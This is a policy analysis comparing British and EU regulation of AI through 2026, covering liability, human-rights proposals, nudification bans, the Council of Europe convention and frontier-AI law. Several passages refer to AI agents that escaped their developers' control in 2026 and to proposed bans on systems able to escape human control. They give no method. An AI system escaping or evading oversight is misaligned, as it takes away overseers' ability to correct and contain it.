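The Commission had already given up on a law that would have helped people claim compensation. It proposed the AI liability directive in 2022 because people who sue over harm from AI usually have to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is hard when only the company can see how its software works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the system's output unless the company proved otherwise.

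In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive. It did so in a work programme devoted largely to simplification, which supports the view that concern about competitiveness motivated the withdrawal. However, its stated reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement among legislators, so the directive might have failed anyway.

Victims will still be able to claim under a revised product liability directive, which covers software and which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Under its recitals, however, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive will therefore help a patient injured by a faulty AI medical device, but not an applicant rejected by biased software. The EU has kept liability rules for unsafe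 products and dropped the proposal that would have done more for rights.

### What British law already covers

Britain mostly deals with these harms after they happen. The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination, but it also requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by not checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court also found that officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where.

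The case shows that general laws can be applied to an AI system. But the force had been testing the technology since 2017, and the ruling came only because one man, Ed Bridges, took the force to court with the help of a campaign group. Few people who lose a job or a benefit because of a faulty program will do the same, especially if nobody tells them that a program was involved.

The UK Parliament reduced people's protection from automated decisions a year before the EU postponed its own rules. Organisations could previously leave significant decisions entirely to a computer in only a few situations, such as when the person had explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows this on most legal grounds, provided the organisation tells the person, lets them contest the decision and offers human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

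The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks and search engines to protect users, particularly children, from illegal and harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The law has little bearing on the software that employers or benefits offices use.

### Why the Joint Committee found this inadequate

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025, held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. Privacy International, a campaign group, wrote in its *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025) that it had "never seen a technology deployed in the UK with this level of abandon". It complained that governments had spent nearly a decade missing chances to give public-sector AI a proper legal basis.

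In its report of 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused". It had heard about AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without good reason. The committee mainly objected that British law places most responsibility on whoever uses an AI system. Large developers can pass liability on to customers, such as councils, that often lack the expertise or access to find faults such as bias.

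The committee also found that people often don't know AI has affected them, which makes a legal right to challenge a decision much less useful. Computer Weekly reported that at least 13 regulators deal with some part of AI, but none is dedicated to it. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), also says that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release they consider too dangerous.

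Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports, however, that several regulators had told the committee their biggest obstacle was a shortage of resources, not of legal powers. Both complaints can be true. More staff would let the data protection and equality regulators investigate many more employers under existing law, and ministers could pay for that without waiting for a bill. But extra staff would not allow a regulator to block a system before anyone had used it.

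### What the committee asked for

The committee made 20 formal recommendations, as Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, reports. It wanted an AI bill with these main parts:

- **Risk levels.** Systems for shopping or simple administration would face light rules, and riskier ones would face more.
- **Bans.** The committee suggested subliminal techniques, emotional inference and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, with a public consultation on the exact list.
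- **Prior approval.** Providers would need permission before supplying a system with a high risk of harming human rights.
- **Duties along the supply chain.** Designers, developers and users would all have to take steps to prevent harm, according to their role and the seriousness of the risk.
- **Disclosure.** People would learn when a system with significant effects on them was in use, and get an explanation they could understand.
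- **A single regulator.** A new statutory body would take up concerns, set codes of practice and punish offenders.

The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for automated decisions. It said that a human's presence alone does not make a decision fair, since that person may approve whatever the program recommends.

Much of this resembles the AI Act, which the committee thought might be "a useful point of departure" for the supply-chain duties. The committee went further than the EU on prior approval, since the EU lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said no country yet had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose", so he evidently didn't regard the EU's law as a finished model.

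The committee would also ban very powerful systems that risked widespread and very serious harm, including those able to escape effective human control. British policy had first treated loss of control as a security issue, but the committee treated it as a threat to human rights. Its proposals, like the AI Act, placed discrimination and loss of control within a single risk framework. This is the clearest British move towards EU framing so far, though it came from Parliament rather than ministers.

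### What ministers accepted and refused

The government missed its 14 November deadline to reply. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), the heads of several rights groups and other experts protested that the government's approach "systematically overlooks the human rights implications" of AI. The delay alone is poor evidence for that charge, because Andy Burnham had just broken up the department that handled AI policy.

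Ministers have made their positions on the committee's demands clearer elsewhere. They accept that AI policy should protect human rights, but have relied on existing law to do it. In March 2026, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), Baroness Lloyd wrote that Britain already met its obligations, including through the Human Rights Act. But that Act binds public authorities and gives little direct help against a private employer or the developer of its software.

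Ministers also did not accept the case for an AI bill. Nine days after the committee reported, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to another committee that the government's "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people" (Narayan, 2026). He kept "the full range of potential interventions" open but did not mention rights. He was answering questions about AI security, so the omission proves little. Jonathan Reynolds's fear of losing access to the newest models is a reasonable objection to testing duties for frontier developers, but a much weaker one to making a recruitment firm tell applicants that a program has scored them.

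The bill that Labour originally promised would not have satisfied the committee either. In October 2025, a witness told a parliamentary inquiry that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to evidence published by UK Parliament. The witness also pointed out that the AI Opportunities Action Plan did not mention human rights. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reports that other witnesses expected the government's approach to disenfranchise more of the public.

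MPs who work mainly on business have since taken up some of the same concerns. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included a chapter on digital rights in its report on frontier AI and counted liability and redress among ten gaps in British policy.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Britain and the EU both signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, calls it the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries that join must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and uphold principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. They must also assess risks throughout a system's life, give people enough information to challenge decisions that significantly affect their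 rights, and consider whether some uses need a ban.

The convention has large exceptions. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each country may either apply the convention's obligations or choose "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. National defence is outside its scope, countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and most research is exempt until a system is in use. Hoxtell therefore expects the convention to have limited effect, although its flexible principles should help it keep up with the technology.

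Britain had signed but not ratified the convention by October 2026, according to Rijo. The Joint Committee wanted its proposed bill to give the convention full effect, and *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), by the civil society group ECNL, had also called for quick ratification. Ratification matters less in the EU, where the AI Act already imposes more detailed duties on companies and is the main means of implementing the convention.

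British ministers and their critics disagree about what ratifying the convention would change. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords that it "would set binding duties on the UK", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). In June 2026 he asked when ratification would happen and reminded ministers that they had said the convention would enhance existing laws. Baroness Lloyd replied that it "does not create new human rights obligations" and leaves countries broad discretion over how to implement it, according to Hansard.

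Both descriptions are fair. The convention repeats rights that Britain already recognises, but it also requires the government to have some system for assessing AI's risks to them. Lloyd's answer doesn't explain the delay, since a treaty that required nothing new should have been easy to ratify within two years. Perhaps ministers doubt that non-binding principles applied by separate regulators would meet the convention's requirement.

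### Nudification apps

Britain and the EU have moved much faster against AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. In January 2026, after Grok users generated sexualised images of women and children on X, Ofcom and the Commission both opened investigations under their laws on online platforms. Britain and the EU then introduced new rules on the tools by different routes.

The EU banned nudification through the AI Act. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal contained no such ban, but Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations. According to the Commission, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Nudification is now on the Act's list of prohibited practices, alongside social scoring. Violations carry the Act's largest fines, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

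Britain used criminal law. The Data (Use and Access) Act made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In December 2025, as part of a strategy on violence against women and girls, the government promised to outlaw tools for making such images, and pursued the ban through a crime bill.

British rules on nudification apps start from a sexual offence and extend to the technology, while the EU rules start from a ban on selling the product. If a man uses such an app on a photograph of a colleague, he commits a crime in Britain by making the picture, and under the government's plan the seller of the app would face prosecution too. In the EU, the AI Act's ban applies to the seller, but the Act does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the man's liability depends on his country's criminal law.

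Britain and the EU now both want to remove tools that make fake nude images, which is good evidence that they have converged on this particular harm. It is poor evidence that they will converge on discrimination, which is harder to detect and involves products with more defenders. Victims of a fake nude image know that someone has wronged them, and hardly any company will defend the product in public. In hiring, a rejected applicant may never suspect the software, and many respectable employers want to use it.

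Children's safety is another exception to the usual contrast between Britain and the EU, as the British ban on social media for under-16s shows. British ministers are willing to regulate everyday harms when they can present them as crimes or dangers to children, but they have been much less willing to regulate bias and surveillance.

### A later date or a weaker commitment?

The Omnibus changed the timetable but appears to have left the EU's framing intact. Legislators kept the high-risk category, the duties attached to it and the references to fundamental rights, and they added a ban. Separately, member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt new rules on platform work, under which a delivery company may not leave the decision to dismiss a rider to an algorithm. If the EU had lost interest in rights at work, it would probably have postponed those rules too.

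But the delay has lasting effects, because more high-risk systems can reach the market before the duties begin. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, those systems are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply, but private companies have no such deadline. A recruitment firm that launches its software in 2027 could therefore sell the same version for years without meeting the new standards.

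The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 as planned. The rules on hiring, credit and policing had been due to start the same day, but the EU postponed them by at least 16 months because protecting rights had become expensive for business. During that time, the EU will supervise frontier models more strictly than recruitment software, which nobody had intended. This looks more like a change of priorities than a change in what EU law treats as harmful.

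Whether the change lasts depends partly on the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission issued a draft at about the same time as the final text of the Omnibus. A narrow reading of the category or a second postponement would weaken protection permanently without another vote.

Until the end of 2027, a job applicant rejected by a computer program will have to rely mainly on equality and data protection law, whether in Munich or Manchester. The applicant in Munich has somewhat better protection, because the EU still limits fully automated decisions more strictly than Britain does. In 2023 the EU's highest court extended that limit to credit scores on which lenders rely heavily, even if a lender's employee formally makes the decision.

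## What British and EU regulation of frontier AI may look like after 2026

British MPs and ministers still disagree about whether to have a law on frontier AI. The EU already has one, but the Commission has not yet fined anyone under it, and lawyers dispute whether it covers models used only inside the company that built them. How Britain and the EU handle these questions will affect how similar their regulation can become.

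### The case for a British law

The most detailed recent case for a British law comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Seven of its 11 MPs, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to Labour, so the pressure comes partly from the government's own side. The committee began on 13 October 2026 by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Byrne said that companies must not have "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

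Five weeks later the MPs published *Guardrails for growth*, which begins with the economic case for AI. They calculate from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But they argue that people and businesses will not adopt a technology they distrust, and that the escaped agents of 2026 had damaged trust in AI. Matt Clifford had cited the same worry when he recommended support for AISI, but the MPs think that is no longer enough. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or that a company will disclose an incident. It also does not oblige anyone to act when AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety.

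They found ten gaps in British policy. The table sets each beside the nearest EU rule.

| What Britain lacks, according to the committee | Nearest EU rule |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Each company sets its own thresholds and justifies them to the AI Office |
| Statutory access to models | The Commission can demand access to evaluate a model |
| Independent checks on safety claims | The code usually requires outside testers |
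| Controls on training, containment and use inside companies | Risk management from the start of training, though its reach is in dispute |
| Safety evidence before release | A report to the AI Office, normally by the day of release |
| Mandatory incident reports | A first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| A power to restrict or halt a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
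| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Open models with systemic risk carry the same safety duties, with no separate regime |
| Liability and redress | Compensation for injury and damage, but not for discrimination alone |
| Protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |

The EU has at least partly addressed all ten gaps on the list. A British government that filled them all would have a frontier law much like the EU's, even though the MPs argued for it on grounds of trust and growth. It would also have to solve some problems that the EU has not. Neither side has common thresholds for unacceptable risk, and a recall does little once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights. The committee was particularly worried about Chinese open models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

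The MPs want a regulator separate from AISI that can stop models. The separation is meant to protect AISI's relationship with developers, who might be less frank with a tester that could also block their product. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for a single AI regulator, but one that would cover AI in general and mainly protect people's rights. Some Conservatives oppose the idea. Lord Harper, a former minister, told the Lords in June that existing regulators should apply common principles and balance them against their growth duties, according to Parallel Parliament.

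The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought that, besides a regulator, Britain might need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The general duty would be the largest departure from the EU's method. British health and safety law puts a similar duty on employers, who have to keep workers reasonably safe even if no rule covers a particular machine. Such a duty can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, which is useful with AI. But developers would find it hard to know when they had done enough, at least until somebody defined acceptable harm.

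### Burnham wants an agreement first

Andy Burnham gave his answer to a different group of MPs, the Commons liaison committee, on 30 November. He wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In September he had offered Britain as an honest broker between governments, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. By November he had four "guardrails" to offer them:

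- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails cover several of the ten gaps the committee identified, but they include no power to stop a model, no liability rules and no protection for whistleblowers. Burnham also left open whether the compact would be binding. AISI was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and those details should make the guardrails more specific.

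He argues for approaching other countries first because most developers are outside Britain. The committee conceded that American and Chinese firms, which are beyond the reach of British law, build most of the advanced models. An agreement that included the United States and China could therefore achieve more than an act of Parliament.

Burnham's plan to reach an agreement first and legislate afterwards may take too long. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that AISI's directors had just warned him that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Manchester summit is not until November 2027. If the directors are right, a government that waits a year for an agreement, and then drafts a law to carry it out, could be legislating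 after the acceleration has begun. The directors stressed how uncertain they were, and their letter did not argue for any particular law.

In the meantime, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. These measures respond partly to an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham thought hackers had carried out with AI tools. According to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Kanishka Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks. Barker added that Burnham's timetable could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

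### Would a law cost Britain its access to models?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further than Burnham on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" by legislating (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and thought that having rules but no developers to regulate was as bad as having all the developers and no rules. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). This last point does not count against the committee, which had said that no single approach would be sufficient.

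The worry about access is more serious, but it combines two kinds of access. British hospitals, banks and software firms want to buy the best models, while AISI wants to examine them before they go on sale. A law could affect one kind of access without affecting the other.

The best available evidence on sales comes from the EU, and it is fairly reassuring. Most of the leading American developers signed the EU code and still sell there. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's figures, the share of models delayed or withheld differed by only four percentage points between Britain and the EU, and that gap includes models that were released late.

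There are two reasons for caution. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how companies behave after a large one. Britain also has only about 69 million people, compared with about 450 million in the EU, so a developer that accepts an expensive procedure to keep European customers might not do so for British ones alone.

AISI's early access is more fragile, and officials fear that a new regulator could endanger it, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. Losing that access would matter because British defenders need early warning of results like AISI's recent finding that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. But voluntary access has proved unreliable even without a regulator, as Anthropic's reported refusal in September 2026 showed.

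The EU has also kept some voluntary access while gaining legal powers. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine both companies. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act's rules for these models, so its position resembles the one the committee wants for AISI. One example over a few months is not conclusive, especially as the Commission was still only asking questions, but it counts against the claim that developers will necessarily stop cooperating voluntarily if a separate regulator has power over them.

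Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and he is right about the law. The EU regulates American developers this way, by attaching duties to models on its market. Parliament could likewise require a company to provide evidence about its work in California before it sells in Britain. Britain also has more direct leverage over one leading developer, Google DeepMind, because its headquarters are in London. Byrne's reply does not settle whether companies would accept the terms.

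That probably depends on how much the British terms differed from the EU's. A company that has written a safety report for the AI Office could send much the same report to a British regulator with little extra work. If Britain demanded its own tests, with its own thresholds and a long wait for approval, the company might well launch there last. Reynolds's argument is therefore much stronger against a distinctive British law than against one that copied the EU's. This is inconvenient for ministers who also value their freedom to differ from Brussels, because the law least likely to put access at risk would be the one closest to the EU's.

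Not all senior officials share his view of testing. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had just called for tests before release to become the norm, according to Constantin. That does not necessarily mean she wants a law, but Britain has had roughly this kind of international norm since Bletchley, and companies may ignore it.

Ministers have left themselves some room to regulate frontier AI. In April Narayan wrote that "the vast majority of AI systems" should face regulation at the point of use, according to Hansard. He had been asked about systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, which may well belong to the minority. In September the government declined to support the Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, which Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, thought unlikely to become law. But the government said it was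 exploring narrower measures against threats to national security, and the clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill followed within weeks.

### What the EU has to decide

The Commission's next big decision is whether to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which people familiar with its plans expected by January 2027. An investigation could end in binding commitments, for instance to keep test models off the internet, instead of a fine. Commitments would be quicker, and both sides could present them as a result. A fine would be a clearer warning, but the companies could challenge it in the EU's courts, and a judgment might take years.

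A case might also settle whether the Act covers models used only inside companies. The Commission could avoid that question if it accused a company of poor risk management, but would have to face it if it accused the company over the escape itself. If the court then ruled against the Commission on that point, only legislators could extend the Act to those models.

The EU could close the gap on internal use in more than one way. The Commission could publish guidance on when internal use counts as putting a model into service, but guidance cannot extend the law. A revised code of practice could include promises about internal use, though it would cover only the companies that signed it, while an amendment to the AI Act would cover all companies. The Commission has so far insisted that it needs no new powers, and would find it embarrassing to ask for them while bringing its first cases.

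AISI's directors have warned about AI that builds better AI. A company would use such a system in its own laboratory long before it sold anything, which makes the question of how to regulate internal use more urgent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed internal use, training and containment among the ten gaps it identified. If ministers took up that recommendation, Britain could have clearer rules on internal use than the EU.

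Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028, including whether it has enough powers and resources. The Commission's report on the whole Act is due a year later and must cover whether the EU needs a separate agency. If the Commission waited for the 2028 evaluation before proposing stronger rules, those rules would probably not take effect before the spring of 2029, shortly before the next European elections. Even the Digital Omnibus, which was urgent, took about eight months to become law.

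The code of practice can change sooner. The AI Office has to monitor how well it works and encourage revisions, particularly as technical standards appear. Under the Act, companies can use codes to show compliance until there is a European standard, so a standard may eventually replace the code. A revised code or a new standard could change which risks companies have to look for. If discrimination returned to the mandatory list, EU and British priorities would diverge again. Common thresholds for weapons or loss of control would make it easier for AISI and the AI Office to judge the same test result in the same way.

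The EU also faces opposing pressure to simplify its rules. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it began a wider "fitness check" of its digital laws, which could lead to further cuts. The rules for high-risk systems are the most vulnerable, because companies have already won one postponement. The frontier rules have been safer so far. The Omnibus did not change their enforcement date, and the escaped agents have made them harder to oppose. Large developers may still ask for shorter reports or fewer outside tests, and could present such changes as technical improvements to the code.

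### Four paths

Few forecasts have been published, and most are qualitative. The law firm Skadden told companies to plan for fragmentation, and Figueiredo made a prediction about a single bill. None of the forecasts includes a probability for any of the outcomes below. More than one of these outcomes could happen, since Britain could take narrow powers in 2027 and pass a broader law later.

Britain would pass a law close to the EU's only if ministers stopped believing that they get better access without one. They might change their minds if another developer refused access, if Britain had a serious incident that AISI could have caught, or if there was evidence that companies had stayed in the EU after the first fines. The law would add the least work if it accepted the documents that companies already send to Brussels. The next general election is due by August 2029, so ministers would risk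 running out of time if they had not introduced a bill by early 2028.

Britain may regulate frontier AI through narrow security powers. Ministers have already begun to do so with the cyber bill, and could continue without changing their minds about anything. On 30 November they announced another amendment, which would commit them to review whether the bill should cover government services. Further attacks on hospitals or government departments would make more such powers likelier. Britain would then have some binding powers over developers, but would justify them as protecting essential services. They might not cover a model that deceived its users or escaped control inside a foreign laboratory.

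Britain and the EU could converge by applying the same international compact. The EU is a member of the G20 in its own right, and could accept Burnham's guardrails with little trouble because its code already contains most of them. Henna Virkkunen's demand for AI under human direction is almost the same as his first guardrail. Agreement across the whole G20 would be harder, because it works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia. The New Delhi declaration shows how much governments may have to leave out to get every signature. A compact would do most for convergence if it contained thresholds and deadlines that officials could check, but even then the EU could apply it by law and Britain by voluntary agreement.

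Byrne's committee would like something firmer and has called for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. But Britain had still not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention two years after signing it, so a text agreed in Manchester might not bind Britain before the end of the decade.

American pressure could cause Britain and the EU to diverge again. If the Commission fined OpenAI and Washington answered with tariffs, British ministers might promise not to copy EU rules in return for a trade deal or guaranteed access to models. The November 2026 summit left room for this, since both sides kept their "regulatory autonomy" in digital policy. If the EU also gave way and weakened the code, the result would look more like parallel movement than divergence. American pressure could also backfire by strengthening Ritchie's case that a British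 regulator would give Britain bargaining power.

In Britain, narrow security powers are the furthest advanced option. They are compatible with Burnham's search for a compact, so current policy is most naturally read as pursuing both. The case for expecting a broader law rests mainly on events that have not happened yet. No comparable break is in sight in the EU, where the Commission is more likely to enforce its frontier rules, argue about their exact scope and cut some of the paperwork than to abandon them.

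### Dates to watch in 2027 and 2028

Some of these dates are in law, while others depend on politicians keeping to their plans.

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | British reply to the Commons committee due, two months after publication | Whether ministers accept statutory access to models or a separate regulator |
| Early 2027 | Possible EU investigations; planned launch of the UK-EU digital partnership | Whether the EU case covers unreleased models, and whether the partnership gives AISI and the AI Office joint work |
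| Spring 2027 | Roughly the latest time to propose another delay to high-risk rules, if it took as long as the Omnibus | A proposal would suggest that rights are still losing ground |
| July 2027 | The EU code turns two | Any revision to the mandatory risks, thresholds or internal use |
| 2 August 2027 | EU deadline for models sold before August 2025 | Whether companies comply or withdraw older models |
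| November 2027 | G20 summit in Manchester | Whether the compact has deadlines and checks, and whether the US and China join |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin | Whether they begin at all |
| 2027 or 2028 | Next King's Speech | A named AI bill, which the speech of 2024 lacked |
| 2 August 2028 | EU evaluation of the AI Office due; duties for AI in regulated products begin | A request for more powers or staff |
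| November 2028 | American presidential election | Whether the next president wants federal rules for developers, which would weaken Reynolds's argument |

The reply due in January may come late, since ministers had already missed the deadline for answering the Joint Committee on Human Rights. AISI's access to new models may be a better guide to future regulation than any of these, though it has no set date. Ministers will have little reason to legislate if developers keep handing over unreleased models through 2027, but if another developer refuses, they will have to explain what they would have lost by passing a law.
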